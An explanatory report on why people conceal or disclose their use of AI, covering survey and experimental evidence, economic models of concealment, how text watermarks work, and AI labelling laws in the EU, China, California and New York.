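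*Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you* (Cawley, 2026) describes another reason people may hide their skill with AI, which is to keep an advantage by preventing colleagues from copying it. These people may not expect anyone to think less of them for using AI. Other workers overstate how much AI has helped them, according to *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026). Where managers reward AI use, workers can benefit from disclosing it, so a survey may overcount use.

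### How much people under-report AI use

People who hide AI use from a manager or teacher may also hide it in a survey. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tested this by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. The figure for peers' use was about 30 percentage points higher than the figure for the students' own use. The two should roughly match if everyone answered honestly and knew what their peers did.

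The researchers suspect that students understate their own use out of shame. Kale told KQED that students don't want their peers to think them dishonest or unable to do the work. KQED points out that students may also overestimate how much others use AI. They hear a lot about it, and a few conspicuous users could give the impression that everyone does it. The 30-point gap could therefore come from either error or both, and it probably overstates how much students under-report their use.

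A list experiment avoids this problem because nobody has to guess about anyone else. Researchers give one random group a list of harmless statements and a second group the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used a chatbot to cheat". People report only how many statements are true of them, so no one can tell who admitted to cheating:

share who cheat = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

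If the averages were 1.8 and 1.5, for example, about 30% of people would have cheated. Nguyen and Goto used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* and found almost three times as much AI cheating as students admitted to when asked directly.

This is stronger evidence of under-reporting, but it concerns cheating, which students have more reason to hide than ordinary AI use. An employee who uses an approved chatbot to draft emails may answer a survey honestly. List experiments are also imprecise, because the harmless statements add random variation to the counts.

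### Readers and writers disagree about when to disclose

Authors may not disclose their use of AI because they don't think it needs mentioning, but readers tend to expect more disclosure. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, cite a Trusting News survey of more than 6,000 people in which 93.8% of news readers wanted journalists to disclose AI use.

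In August 2025, Fang and colleagues compared readers' and writers' views directly by giving 727 American adults a short description of a piece of writing made with AI. They randomly assigned each person to imagine being its reader or its writer, and asked whether disclosing the AI use was necessary. The descriptions varied the purpose of the text and how the writer had used AI, but all stated that nobody had explicitly forbidden using it.

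The odds that writers thought disclosure necessary were 79.7% lower than the odds for readers. Odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who say no, so if 80% of readers said yes (odds of 4), about 45% of writers would (odds of 0.81). Because of how the researchers built their model, this figure applies only to one kind of case, in which, among other things, the writer gave the AI little direction. Averaged over all the kinds of AI use they described, the odds for writers were about 52% lower, calculated from the model's coefficients. If 80% of readers said yes, about 66% of writers would.

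The gap between readers and writers depended mainly on how closely the writer had directed the AI. Readers thought disclosure much less necessary when the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it, but writers did not. As a result, the two groups nearly agreed about closely directed work and disagreed most about work in which the AI took the lead, the work readers most wanted labelled.

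Both sides thought disclosure more necessary when the writer had copied the AI's text with few changes, or could not have produced similar work alone. Neither the writer's effort nor the purpose of the text made a detectable difference. This suggests that people judge the need for disclosure differently from quality, since how much they enjoy a story is closely tied to how much effort they believe went into it.

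Participants were randomly assigned to imagine being a writer, so the gap can't come from writers being a different sort of person. Fang and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own contribution to joint work, or stop noticing AI once it is built into their everyday tools. Participants who imagined being writers may also have expected to be judged, but they had no real reputation or money at stake.

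### Other reasons for not disclosing

These counts and surveys show that a lot of AI use goes undisclosed, but not how much of it people conceal for fear of a penalty. Habit could also explain some of it, since writers have long-standing conventions for thanking an editor or naming a co-author, but none as settled for crediting a chatbot. Fang and colleagues cite work by Draxler and colleagues in which people were less likely to acknowledge help from an AI than the same kind of help from a person. The lack of a settled convention would explain that result as well as embarrassment would.

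Unclear rules are another reason people don't disclose AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that only 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a policy on disclosing it. The four major societies in the field all had one, but none specified what details a disclosure should contain. Students get mixed messages from their teachers, Imas says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). Some teachers allow AI with a citation and others ban it, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*. A student who doesn't know whether a teacher would count grammar correction as AI use may not disclose it, without meaning to deceive anyone.

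People may also honestly believe that minor use doesn't count. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite Yusuf and colleagues' survey of 777 researchers, in which likely reasons for non-disclosure included authors judging their own use appropriate and feeling that using AI had become normal. Few authors disclose using a spellchecker, and someone who thinks of AI as a better spellchecker would see no reason to disclose it either.

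A conference could test these explanations by randomly varying its submission form. If unclear rules are the main obstacle, a checklist that names each use of AI should produce many more disclosures. If authors fear a penalty, they should disclose more when the conference promises to hide their answers from reviewers. Mohapatra and Pruthi already recommend hiding disclosures about language help during review, because these disclosures could reveal that an author is not a native English speaker and expose the paper to prejudice unrelated to AI.

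## Economic models of when concealing AI use pays

A well-known result in economics predicts that sellers shouldn't gain by staying silent about a product's weaknesses. Suppose five sellers offer sealed boxes that hold 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 apples, and buyers pay $1 for each apple they expect to find. If every seller stays silent, each box sells for $50, because the boxes hold 50 apples on average. The sellers with 75 and 100 apples label their boxes to earn more. The remaining boxes hold 25 apples on average, so the seller with 50 adds a label too, and then the seller with 25. Buyers can then work out that the unlabelled box is empty.

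This is called unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), Grossman showed that it works even for a seller who has no competitors and will never deal with the buyer again. If that seller promises "at least six apples" on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

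The argument works only if buyers can verify claims, so that sellers can't lie, and if disclosure costs nothing. Buyers must also assume the worst about any seller who stays silent, which requires them to believe that the seller knows the truth. With AI, they may not believe this. A publisher, for example, may not know whether a freelance illustrator used an image generator, so its silence could be innocent.

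### Silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many of the other players were not sceptical enough when information was withheld. On average, the informed players predicted this accurately, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

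The unravelling stops early if buyers are not sceptical enough. If they always expect 30 apples in an unlabelled box, the sellers with 0 and 25 apples will never label theirs. Apple buyers can correct their expectations by opening the box and counting. But someone who buys an illustration may never learn that AI made it, so they have little chance to become more sceptical.

Partial disclosure doesn't seem to make people suspicious either. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory experiment, informed players had either one or two attributes they could reveal. When they had two, they revealed more unfavourable information because they expected others to be suspicious if they revealed only one, but the others did not become more sceptical. An author who admits using AI for a book's cover might therefore raise few doubts about the text.

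### Who would have to speak first

In the apple market, the sellers with the best boxes disclose first. If buyers value human work more, human makers would have to start the unravelling by proving that they did not use AI. Labelling rules instead require disclosure from people who used AI, and they have nothing to gain from it. Even if buyers assume that unlabelled work was made with AI, an AI user who stays silent does no worse than one who discloses.

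Human makers often can't supply the proof. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers. "Made without AI" is closer to the doctor's claim. When a claim is hard to verify, Grossman proposes a warranty tied to something buyers can observe later, such as a car breaking down. An artist could offer a refund if a detector flags the work, but a detector that is right 60% of the time would flag 40% of honest artists' work.

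Denying AI use without proof may even backfire. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) paid people to count small pictures in five grids and let most of them press a button to see an AI's correct answer. Another 491 British adults then learned either how often each worker had used the button or how often the worker claimed to have used it. They could spend their own money, for no gain, to destroy the worker's bonus, and each token they spent destroyed five. All the workers they judged had perfect scores.

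Workers who claimed not to have used AI lost more of their bonus than workers whom the researchers had observed not using it. Among heavy users, however, those who admitted it lost less than those whose use the researchers had observed. Participants therefore gave heavy users some credit for honesty but were suspicious of workers who said they had used none. Each participant judged all the cases one after another, which may have drawn attention to the difference between a claim and an observation.

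### The concealment threshold

If silence doesn't give AI use away, a creator has to weigh the certain cost of a label against the risk of exposure. Juan Wu, Zhe Zhang and Amit Mehra model this choice in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, for a platform that requires creators to label AI content. The model uses five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Value of the AI content when it has no label (equivalent human work = 1) |
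| f | Share of that value the content keeps under an AI label |
| k | Share of the labelled value it keeps if the platform exposes concealment |
| b | Detection rate |
| p | Sanction on a creator caught concealing, in the same units as v |

A creator who discloses AI use receives *fv*. One who conceals it receives *v* if the detector misses the work, and *fkv* minus the sanction if it doesn't. The average payoff from concealment is therefore:

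(1 − b)v + b(fkv − p)

Production costs and the platform's commission affect both payoffs equally, so they drop out of the comparison. Concealment pays when this average is greater than *fv*. Collecting the terms that contain *f* gives:

(1 − b)v − bp > fv(1 − bk)

Dividing by *v*(1 − *bk*) gives the threshold:

f < [(1 − b)v − bp] / [v(1 − bk)]

Suppose AI work is as good as human work (v = 1), a label halves its value (f = 0.5), and being caught concealing it removes a further fifth (k = 0.8). Disclosure earns 0.5. With a detection rate of 60% and no sanction, concealment earns an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so it pays better than disclosure. A sanction of 0.3 on detection lowers that average to 0.46, which makes disclosure the better choice.

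| Detection rate | Sanction | Concealment pays if f is below | Or if a label removes more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.77 | 23% |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.42 | 58% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.36 | 64% |

In this example, a sanction worth 30% of the revenue from a human-made work deters concealment almost as well as raising the detection rate from 60% to 90%. To deter concealment, exposure must also cost more than disclosure. With no sanction and k = 1, being caught costs no more than disclosing, so the threshold is 1 and concealment pays whenever a label lowers the work's value at all.

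The detection rate may be far below 60% when nobody checks with software. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites a blind test by Deezer and Ipsos in eight countries, in which 97% of listeners could not tell AI music from human music. With a detection rate of 5% and no sanction, concealment pays for anyone who would lose more than about 1% of a work's value by labeling it.

### Measured penalties in place of f

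The same inequality implies that, with no sanction, concealment pays when the detection rate is below (1 − f) / (1 − kf). The table uses penalties from the experiments and keeps k at 0.8, an illustrative value that was not measured.

| What fell after disclosure | Size of the fall | f | Concealment pays below a detection rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of creative writing | 6.2% | 0.94 | 25% |
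| Clicks on AI-made beauty banners | 31–42% | 0.58–0.69 | 69–78% |
| Purchases in the 2019 loan calls | 79.7% | 0.20 | 95% |

On these figures, a short-story writer should disclose AI use even if the detector is mediocre, while the lender would conceal its chatbot unless detection were nearly certain. Conlon and Schwardmann found no penalty when buyers bid their own money for computer games. When there is no penalty, f is close to 1 and sellers gain nothing by concealing AI use.

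Putting these numbers into the model assumes that revenue falls by the same percentage as the measured outcome. That is reasonable for purchases but doubtful for ratings. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that revealing AI assistance lowered the perceived quality of manuscripts by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. That drop might not matter for an excellent paper but could lead to rejection for a borderline one, so no single value of f describes the penalty.

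The substitution also assumes that exposure comes early enough to reduce revenue from the same work. A platform can label a video while people are still watching it, but a borrower who learns about the chatbot a week later has already taken the loan. The lender then keeps the full value of that sale and loses only future business, so concealment is more attractive than the table suggests.

Niszczota and Grützner's experiment gives a similar figure for punishment by peers. Participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had relied on AI for every task, which would put f at 0.64. But they may also have destroyed some of the bonus of workers who had no access to AI, so the penalty due to AI use could be smaller.

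### Three outcomes as AI improves

Audiences for different kinds of content dislike AI to different degrees, so in the model f is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across creators. A poet might have a low f and someone who makes spreadsheet tutorials a high one. Creators can also produce content without AI, which costs more but earns a value of 1.

Creators with the lowest f may prefer to work by hand, because their work would be worth almost nothing if the detector flagged it as AI-made. Those with a middling f conceal their AI use, and those with a high f disclose it.

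The size of each group depends on the quality of AI and on the sanction, which the platform sets to maximise its commission. The table gives an example calculated from the model's formulas, using the paper's own illustrative values (a detection rate of 60%, k = 0.8, a 30% commission and a cost of 0.5 for human work) and assuming that AI cuts production costs by 80%.

| Value of unlabelled AI work | Platform's best sanction | Work by hand | Conceal AI | Disclose AI |
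|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0% | 77% | 23% |

In the first row, the platform sets the sanction just high enough that nobody conceals. As AI improves, concealment becomes more tempting, so the sanction needed to prevent it rises. Once AI work is worth more than 1.3, the platform tolerates some concealment because full deterrence costs too much. Above about 1.51, the platform stops imposing sanctions and nobody works by hand.

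The sanction falls to zero because the platform has little interest in disclosure for its own sake. It takes a share of revenue, so without a sanction it prefers to have AI use concealed whenever the creator does. The two disagree only about whether to use AI. Creators count the savings in production costs, which the platform doesn't share, so some use AI even though their handmade work would bring in more revenue. A sanction pushes some of them back to working by hand, but it also makes others label AI work that would have earned more without a label. As AI improves, the platform loses more revenue on those labeled works, until the sanction is no longer worthwhile.

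Better detection has a similar drawback. Once AI content is valuable enough that the platform no longer deters all concealment, a more accurate detector puts more labels on popular work. This lowers the platform's profit, so the platform has no financial reason to improve its detector.

### Who gains from a disclosure rule

Wu, Zhang and Mehra conclude that AI's quality and cost savings must both be intermediate for the platform to prefer a disclosure rule over labelling what its detector catches.

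In the example above, the platform gains from a rule when AI work is worth between 0.43 and 1.30. Below that range no creator uses AI, so the rule has no effect. When AI work is worth 1, the rule raises total revenue by about 15%, because many creators go back to working by hand. Above 1.30, the platform earns more without a rule, so the last two rows of the table describe a platform that has one only because it must, perhaps by law. If the law let the platform choose the sanction, the platform would set it at zero once AI was good enough, and most creators would ignore the rule.

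A disclosure rule lowers creators' total profit whenever it affects them. AI users who would otherwise carry a label only if the detector caught them must now either accept the label for certain or risk a heavier loss. Creators who work by hand with or without the rule earn the same either way, so nobody gains to offset these losses. In the example with AI work worth 1, revenue rises, but creators' total profit falls by about 20% because working by hand costs more.

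This result depends on the model's assumption that creators don't compete, so a human illustrator earns the same no matter how many AI pictures carry labels. If labels led buyers to choose handmade pictures instead, human creators would gain, and the total could rise.

The rule always increases the share of content that is either human-made or correctly labelled. By discouraging AI use, it also raises average quality when AI work is worse than human work and lowers it when AI work is better, unless every creator uses AI with or without the rule.

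### False accusations, future earnings and conscience

The model assumes that creators whose handmade work is wrongly flagged can appeal at no cost and always win. Suppose instead that appeals always fail, and that a creator with f = 0.3 faces a detection rate of 60% and a sanction of 0.3. The detector wrongly flags 40% of this creator's handmade work, which then sells for 0.24 and incurs the sanction, so the average value of handmade work falls from 1 to about 0.58. With the costs in the example, the creator now does better by using AI and concealing it, whereas working by hand was the best choice under free, successful appeals. The threshold between concealment and disclosure doesn't change, but the sanction leads some creators to stop working by hand, even though it was meant to protect human work.

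The model also treats each work as an isolated choice. For someone with a career to protect, exposure also reduces future income, which has the same effect as a larger sanction. With a detection rate of 60% and AI work worth 1, concealment never pays if exposure costs more than two-thirds of the revenue from one human-made work, however much the audience dislikes AI. With a detection rate of 10%, that threshold rises to the revenue from nine such works. An established novelist might lose that much, but someone who can open a new account under another name would not. Concealment should therefore be most common among people with little reputation to lose.

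The model leaves out that some people disclose because they would feel uncomfortable staying silent. Unlike a sanction, this discomfort doesn't depend on being caught. If avoiding it is worth 0.1 to the creator, the threshold with 60% detection and no sanction falls from 0.77 to 0.58.

*AI and the research assistant* (2026) builds such a cost into a model of co-authored papers. Each author bears the full personal cost of silence, but co-authors share the stigma of disclosure, so larger teams should disclose more. The economics papers it examines offer little support for this prediction. Those with AI disclosures had only marginally more authors on average, and single authors disclosed more often than teams of any size. One possible reason is that a team may need everyone's agreement to disclose, and a larger team is more likely to include someone who objects.

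### Audiences that change their minds

The model treats each audience's dislike of AI as fixed, but a label may hurt a creator less when most others use it too, as may have happened with mathematics papers. Suppose f is 0.5 when labels are rare and 0.85 when they are common, with the threshold at 0.77. Creators would then disclose only when labels are already common, so either situation would sustain itself. Two similar markets could therefore settle into opposite habits, and temporary strict enforcement might move a market from concealment to disclosure.

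Audiences may also become suspicious of work without a label. In the model they don't, so undetected AI work always earns its full value *v*. If widespread suspicion cut the price of all unlabelled work by 20%, the 0.77 threshold would fall to about 0.62. If audiences treated all unlabelled work as AI-made, as the unravelling argument predicts, concealment would never pay.

So far, the evidence points towards too much trust in unlabelled work. *Beauty Is Human* reports that when art has no labels, people tend to credit the works they like to humans, whoever made them. Its findings can't establish whether liking a work leads people to think a human made it, or thinking a human made it leads them to like it. In either case, good AI work attracts the least suspicion, and its makers have the most to gain from concealment. In the Instagram experiment, labelling some images also increased belief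 in the unlabelled ones. Mitrevska and colleagues cite research in which warnings had this effect even after the researchers had explained how they chose which items to label.

An imperfect detector can add to this trust. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, studied what happens when the audience sees a noisy public signal about information that someone is withholding. In their laboratory experiment, people disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, and audiences thought better of those who stayed silent. The audience could know less than without the signal, and this loss was greatest when the signal was moderately accurate, good enough to influence people but too poor to replace disclosure. A detector that fails to flag an AI-made picture could reassure buyers in the same way.

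Du, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery*, found signs of this on a digital art platform. When the platform began requiring AI labels, fewer creators evaded them. It later began automatically labelling works whose files contained metadata from AI tools, and evasion rose again as creators learned how the detection worked. Unlabelled works also gained engagement and sales. Du and colleagues compared behaviour before and after each policy change, so other events around the same dates could have contributed. If automatic labelling raised the value of unlabelled work by 10%, the 0.77 threshold would rise to about 0.85, and creators who had disclosed their AI use would start to conceal it.

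Such trust would be badly misplaced in some of the model's outcomes. In the example with AI work worth 1 and no disclosure rule, about 95% of creators use AI and the detector misses 40% of their work, so nearly nine in ten unlabelled works are AI-made. When AI work is worth 1.6, all unlabelled works are AI-made. Audiences that learned this would stop paying extra for unlabelled work, and concealment would lose its advantage. Any remaining human creators who couldn't prove how they worked would lose that premium too.

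## Whether voluntary labelling and watermarking can last

Three parties can choose to mark AI content, and each has a reason not to. Users who label their work may lose sales. An AI provider can watermark everything its system produces, but may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A platform can label whatever its detector flags, but may lose engagement. So far, voluntary marks have lasted mainly where few people could read them or where the party adding them had little to lose.

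Platforms may lose the least from labelling. A listener who skips a track labelled as AI-made may play a human one on the same service, so the uploader loses a royalty but the service loses nothing. Wu, Zhang and Mehra's model doesn't include this switching because the creators in it don't compete with each other. Such switching may help explain why some platforms have acted on their own initiative. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that Snap has stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed, Substack has built in a commercial AI detector, and LinkedIn is testing a button for posts that seem like "AI slop".

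### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

Providers of text models have been more reluctant to watermark their output. By August 2024, OpenAI had been able to detect ChatGPT's text with a watermark for almost two years but was still debating internally whether to release the tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT, but it’s not ready* (2024).

Willison (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on two surveys OpenAI carried out in April 2023. In one, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. The two results are compatible because people can want other people's AI text to be detectable but not their own. The second survey measured only what users said they would do, and "use less" could mean anything from cancelling a subscription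 to writing one fewer email with it.

In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said that people could easily evade the watermark and that it was worried about false positives. The reasons it gave publicly did not include losing customers. Even a low error rate produces many false accusations when the detector checks enough text. A 1% rate applied to a million human-written texts would wrongly flag 10,000.

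OpenAI was also concerned that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. This disclosure penalty would fall on users who had done nothing deceptive. Studies have found that some AI detectors, which judge style, wrongly flag non-native writers. A watermark detector looks only for a hidden signal, so the harm would come from correctly revealing AI use. People who rely on AI for fluent English would have their writing marked more often than people who don't need the help.

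OpenAI was more willing to mark images and audio than text. It has attached signed metadata to images since 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes adding an invisible watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, with a public tool to check for both. OpenAI did not watermark ChatGPT's text until October, after European law required it. This order fits a fear of losing customers who want to pass off AI text as their own, but also OpenAI's stated view that fake images and audio are more dangerous than fake text.

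### How a text watermark works

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which either "grey" or "overcast" could follow. The model normally picks between such words at random, but with the watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the pick. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text's words match the picks the key would have produced.

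In Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, the method appears as a tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens, the key gives each a score, and higher-scoring candidates advance. A simplified version has one match between two candidates, and the key gives every possible token a score of 0 or 1, as if by coin toss. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely. Half the time the model draws the same word twice, so the match changes nothing and the average score is 0.5. The other half of the time it draws both words, and the winner scores 0 only if both words do, so the average is 0.75. Overall:

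average score = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.75) = 0.625

Unwatermarked text averages 0.5. Neither word becomes more common overall, because the key favours "grey" in some contexts and "overcast" in others.

The detector needs enough text to distinguish a score of 0.625 from chance. Unmarked text would score at least 0.625 about 11% of the time over 25 choices like this one, but only about 0.6% of the time over 100. The watermark also requires places where more than one token would make sense. Only one makes sense after "2 + 2 =", for example, and computer code contains many such places.

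A detected watermark shows that Claude probably processed a text, but not that Claude wrote it. Claude's translation of a person's writing carries the mark because Claude chose every word of the translation. When Claude only corrects a person's grammar, it chooses so few words that the mark may be undetectable. The detector can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that Claude heavily edited.

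### Claude's watermark and its users

Anthropic announced that Claude models released from 2 August 2026 would watermark all their text, and that users could not turn this off. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit watermarking by region.

Some customers objected to the watermark immediately. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) relays a *Business Insider* report that dozens of people had posted about cancelling and that four users told reporters they had cancelled. Anthropic said that cancellations had not risen overall. Nemecek and colleagues report that a tool on the code-sharing site GitHub that supposedly removed the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Stars are a kind of bookmark, so the count indicates interest in the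 tool but doesn't show how many people used it.

The evidence suggests that far fewer users left than a provider might have feared from OpenAI's survey. Claude's customers had an obvious alternative in ChatGPT, whose text carried no watermark until October. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* points out that people regularly announce on X that they are leaving AI companies, and that some of those cancelling at the time cited an unrelated newspaper article.

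But Anthropic made its statement within days of the announcement, when it was still describing watermarks as a feature of future models. Cancellation figures also leave out people who keep paying but use Claude less, and people who choose a rival from the start.

Several users told *Business Insider* that a detectable watermark could cause trouble with clients, employers or institutions that restrict AI work. Others objected to the method itself. Daring Fireball's blog post *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) treats a hidden influence on word choice as a corruption of the text.

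Nemecek and colleagues tested whether SynthID-Text's watermark makes writing worse, using its public version on two models that anyone can download. Each model answered 500 questions with and without the watermark. The watermark changed the prose no more than rerunning the models without it did. An AI judge that compared the answers in pairs gave the watermarked ones win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%. On programming problems, one model did equally well with the watermark, and the other's success rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%.

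Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked text in nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini model and found no difference in users' ratings. Little evidence therefore supports the complaint that watermarking makes prose worse, although nobody outside Anthropic can run the same comparison on Claude.

Nemecek and colleagues blame this lack of outside checks for the backlash. Anthropic says that the watermark doesn't identify users, for example, but a provider could secretly give each customer a different key and use it to trace their texts without adding anything to them. Users who can't rule this out may assume they are being traced. Independent audits should calm people who distrust the company's assurances, but not people who fear that a client will find out they used AI, because an audit would only confirm that the watermark works.

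Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, before any European duty applied, so voluntary watermarking can last at least two years. Few people seem to have noticed, and buyers had no simple way to turn the watermark into a visible label. This suggests that customers tolerate a voluntary watermark when it is unlikely to reveal their use of AI, but such a watermark is also less useful for informing readers.

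### The duties in Article 50

Providers serving the European Union can no longer choose whether to mark AI-generated content. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, divides the duties between providers and deployers. Deployers are people and organisations that use an AI system for non-private purposes.

| Duty | Who must comply | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | Standard editing, and output that doesn't substantially change what the user supplied |
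| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | A lighter notice is enough for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work |
| Label AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers whose systems were already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking (Ball 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Under the European Commission's guidelines, the exceptions are narrow. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, one covers strictly technical output that stays within a defined professional group, but it no longer applies if the output reaches a client presentation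 or a public repository.

About 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Commission has judged the Code adequate for the marking and labelling duties, but it doesn't cover the separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Signatories also promise to provide ways of detecting their marks.

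A provider's watermark doesn't relieve a publisher of its own duty to label. The Commission has said that an invisible mark can't replace the visible notice a deepfake needs, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects the same to apply to text. But the labelling duty for text is much narrower than the marking duty, because it covers only text on matters of public interest. These include politics, public health, consumer safety and economic developments open to debate, but ordinary marketing and private messages to clients don't automatically count. Most of the stories, advertisements and personal letters in the experiments on disclosure would therefore need no label under the rule for text.

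The two duties can produce odd results. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that Claude's watermark can appear in text that the model only proofread, which the law exempts, while a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a label. The newspaper only needs a person to review the article properly and take responsibility for it. Barnes & Thornburg advise that a grammar check is not enough and that publishers should document the review.

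This exception gives publishers a legal way to avoid the disclosure penalty. Suppose an article earns €500 and a label would reduce that by 6%, or €30. A publisher that can have it properly reviewed for €20 will do so and leave off the label. Readers then get a checked article but never learn that AI wrote it, which is reasonable if they mainly care about accuracy, but not if they care who wrote it. The publisher also has a reason to do the cheapest review that would satisfy a regulator.

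### Labelling laws in China, California and New York

Under China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, AI providers must add a hidden label to a file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible label. Platforms must check for these labels and warn viewers about suspected AI content, and users must declare AI content when they publish it. Content may therefore be labelled even if the user doesn't declare it, which makes undisclosed AI use more likely to be detected.

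California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European rules. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure and offer a free detection tool, or pay $5,000 per violation for each day they don't comply. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label, but a user who expects the label to reduce sales can leave it off.

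A narrower New York law, signed in December 2025, requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, meaning AI-generated people who look like real actors or models but aren't recognisable as any particular person. It applies only if the advertiser knows the performer is synthetic, so advertisers have some reason not to ask their agencies how they made an advertisement.

### Watermarks that the public can't check

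A watermark raises the detection rate only if someone looks for it. Anthropic offers its text detector in private preview to groups such as regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that need it to comply with the law (Anthropic, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*). OpenAI's detector is open only to approved researchers and expert organisations (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Scott Aaronson, who proposed this kind of watermark in 2022 and has worked at OpenAI, said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

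OpenAI restricts access partly because of false positives and missed watermarks. Tests by Nemecek and colleagues support this concern. Their detector, set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, caught 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and 56–59% of 400-token ones. It did barely better than chance on code. They used a simple detector on small models, so the companies' own tools may do better.

If 100 of 1,000 essays carried a watermark, a detector with those error rates would correctly flag about 59 and wrongly flag nine. If only ten did, it would correctly flag about six and wrongly flag ten, so most accusations would be false. A teacher therefore needs to know roughly how common AI use is before relying on a positive result. Even when the detector is right, the student might have used AI only to translate the essay.

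Restricted access to detectors also protects customers from exposure, whether or not the companies intend this. If a detector catches 59% of marked texts but only one text in ten is checked, about 6% of marked texts are detected. At that rate, without a sanction, almost anyone who faces a disclosure penalty would benefit from concealing their AI use. Students face a higher risk than novelists because schools can apply for Anthropic's detector and ordinary readers can't.

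Providers also have no shared detector. Each uses its own keys, so checking a text means querying every provider separately, and negative results from all of them still don't prove that a person wrote it. A common checking service would make watermarks far more useful. It would also make AI use harder to hide, so a provider that pushed for one on its own might annoy customers who want to hide it.

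Better detection could make the label less fair. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) argues that a watermark reduces all AI use to a yes or no, and gives people who dislike AI a way to attack others for harmless uses. The article mentions a site that rates AI involvement from one to five. A graded label would be more informative, but nobody could verify the grade from a watermark, so creators would have a reason to choose the lowest grade, just as Kickstarter's rules give them a reason to understate AI's role.

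### What a mandate for everyone would change

The main argument for a uniform labelling mandate is that sellers who disclose their AI use would no longer lose customers to competitors who use AI without disclosing it. This is true, but customers could still reject AI work altogether.

Suppose two shops sell AI-made cards, and each sells 110 when neither labels them (the numbers are invented). If only one shop labels its cards, it loses 25 sales, 15 to the other shop and 10 because buyers give up on AI cards. The table shows how many cards a shop sells, depending on whether each shop labels its cards.

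| | Other shop labels | Other shop doesn't label |
|---|---|---|
| This shop labels | 100 | 85 |
| This shop doesn't label | 125 | 110 |

If both shops obey a labelling mandate, each loses ten sales by labelling instead of 25, because customers no longer gain anything by switching shops. But the incentive to cheat is as large as before, since a shop that secretly drops its labels still gains 25 sales, going from 100 to 125. It could gain more if other sellers' labels made its unlabelled cards more believable, as happened on a smaller scale with Instagram images.

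In this example, the shops would also prefer no rule, because each sells 110 cards without labels and 100 with them. They would support a rule only if labels won back customers who avoid both shops for fear of hidden AI. Sellers of human-made cards have a better reason to support it, since some of the customers who stop buying AI cards will buy theirs.

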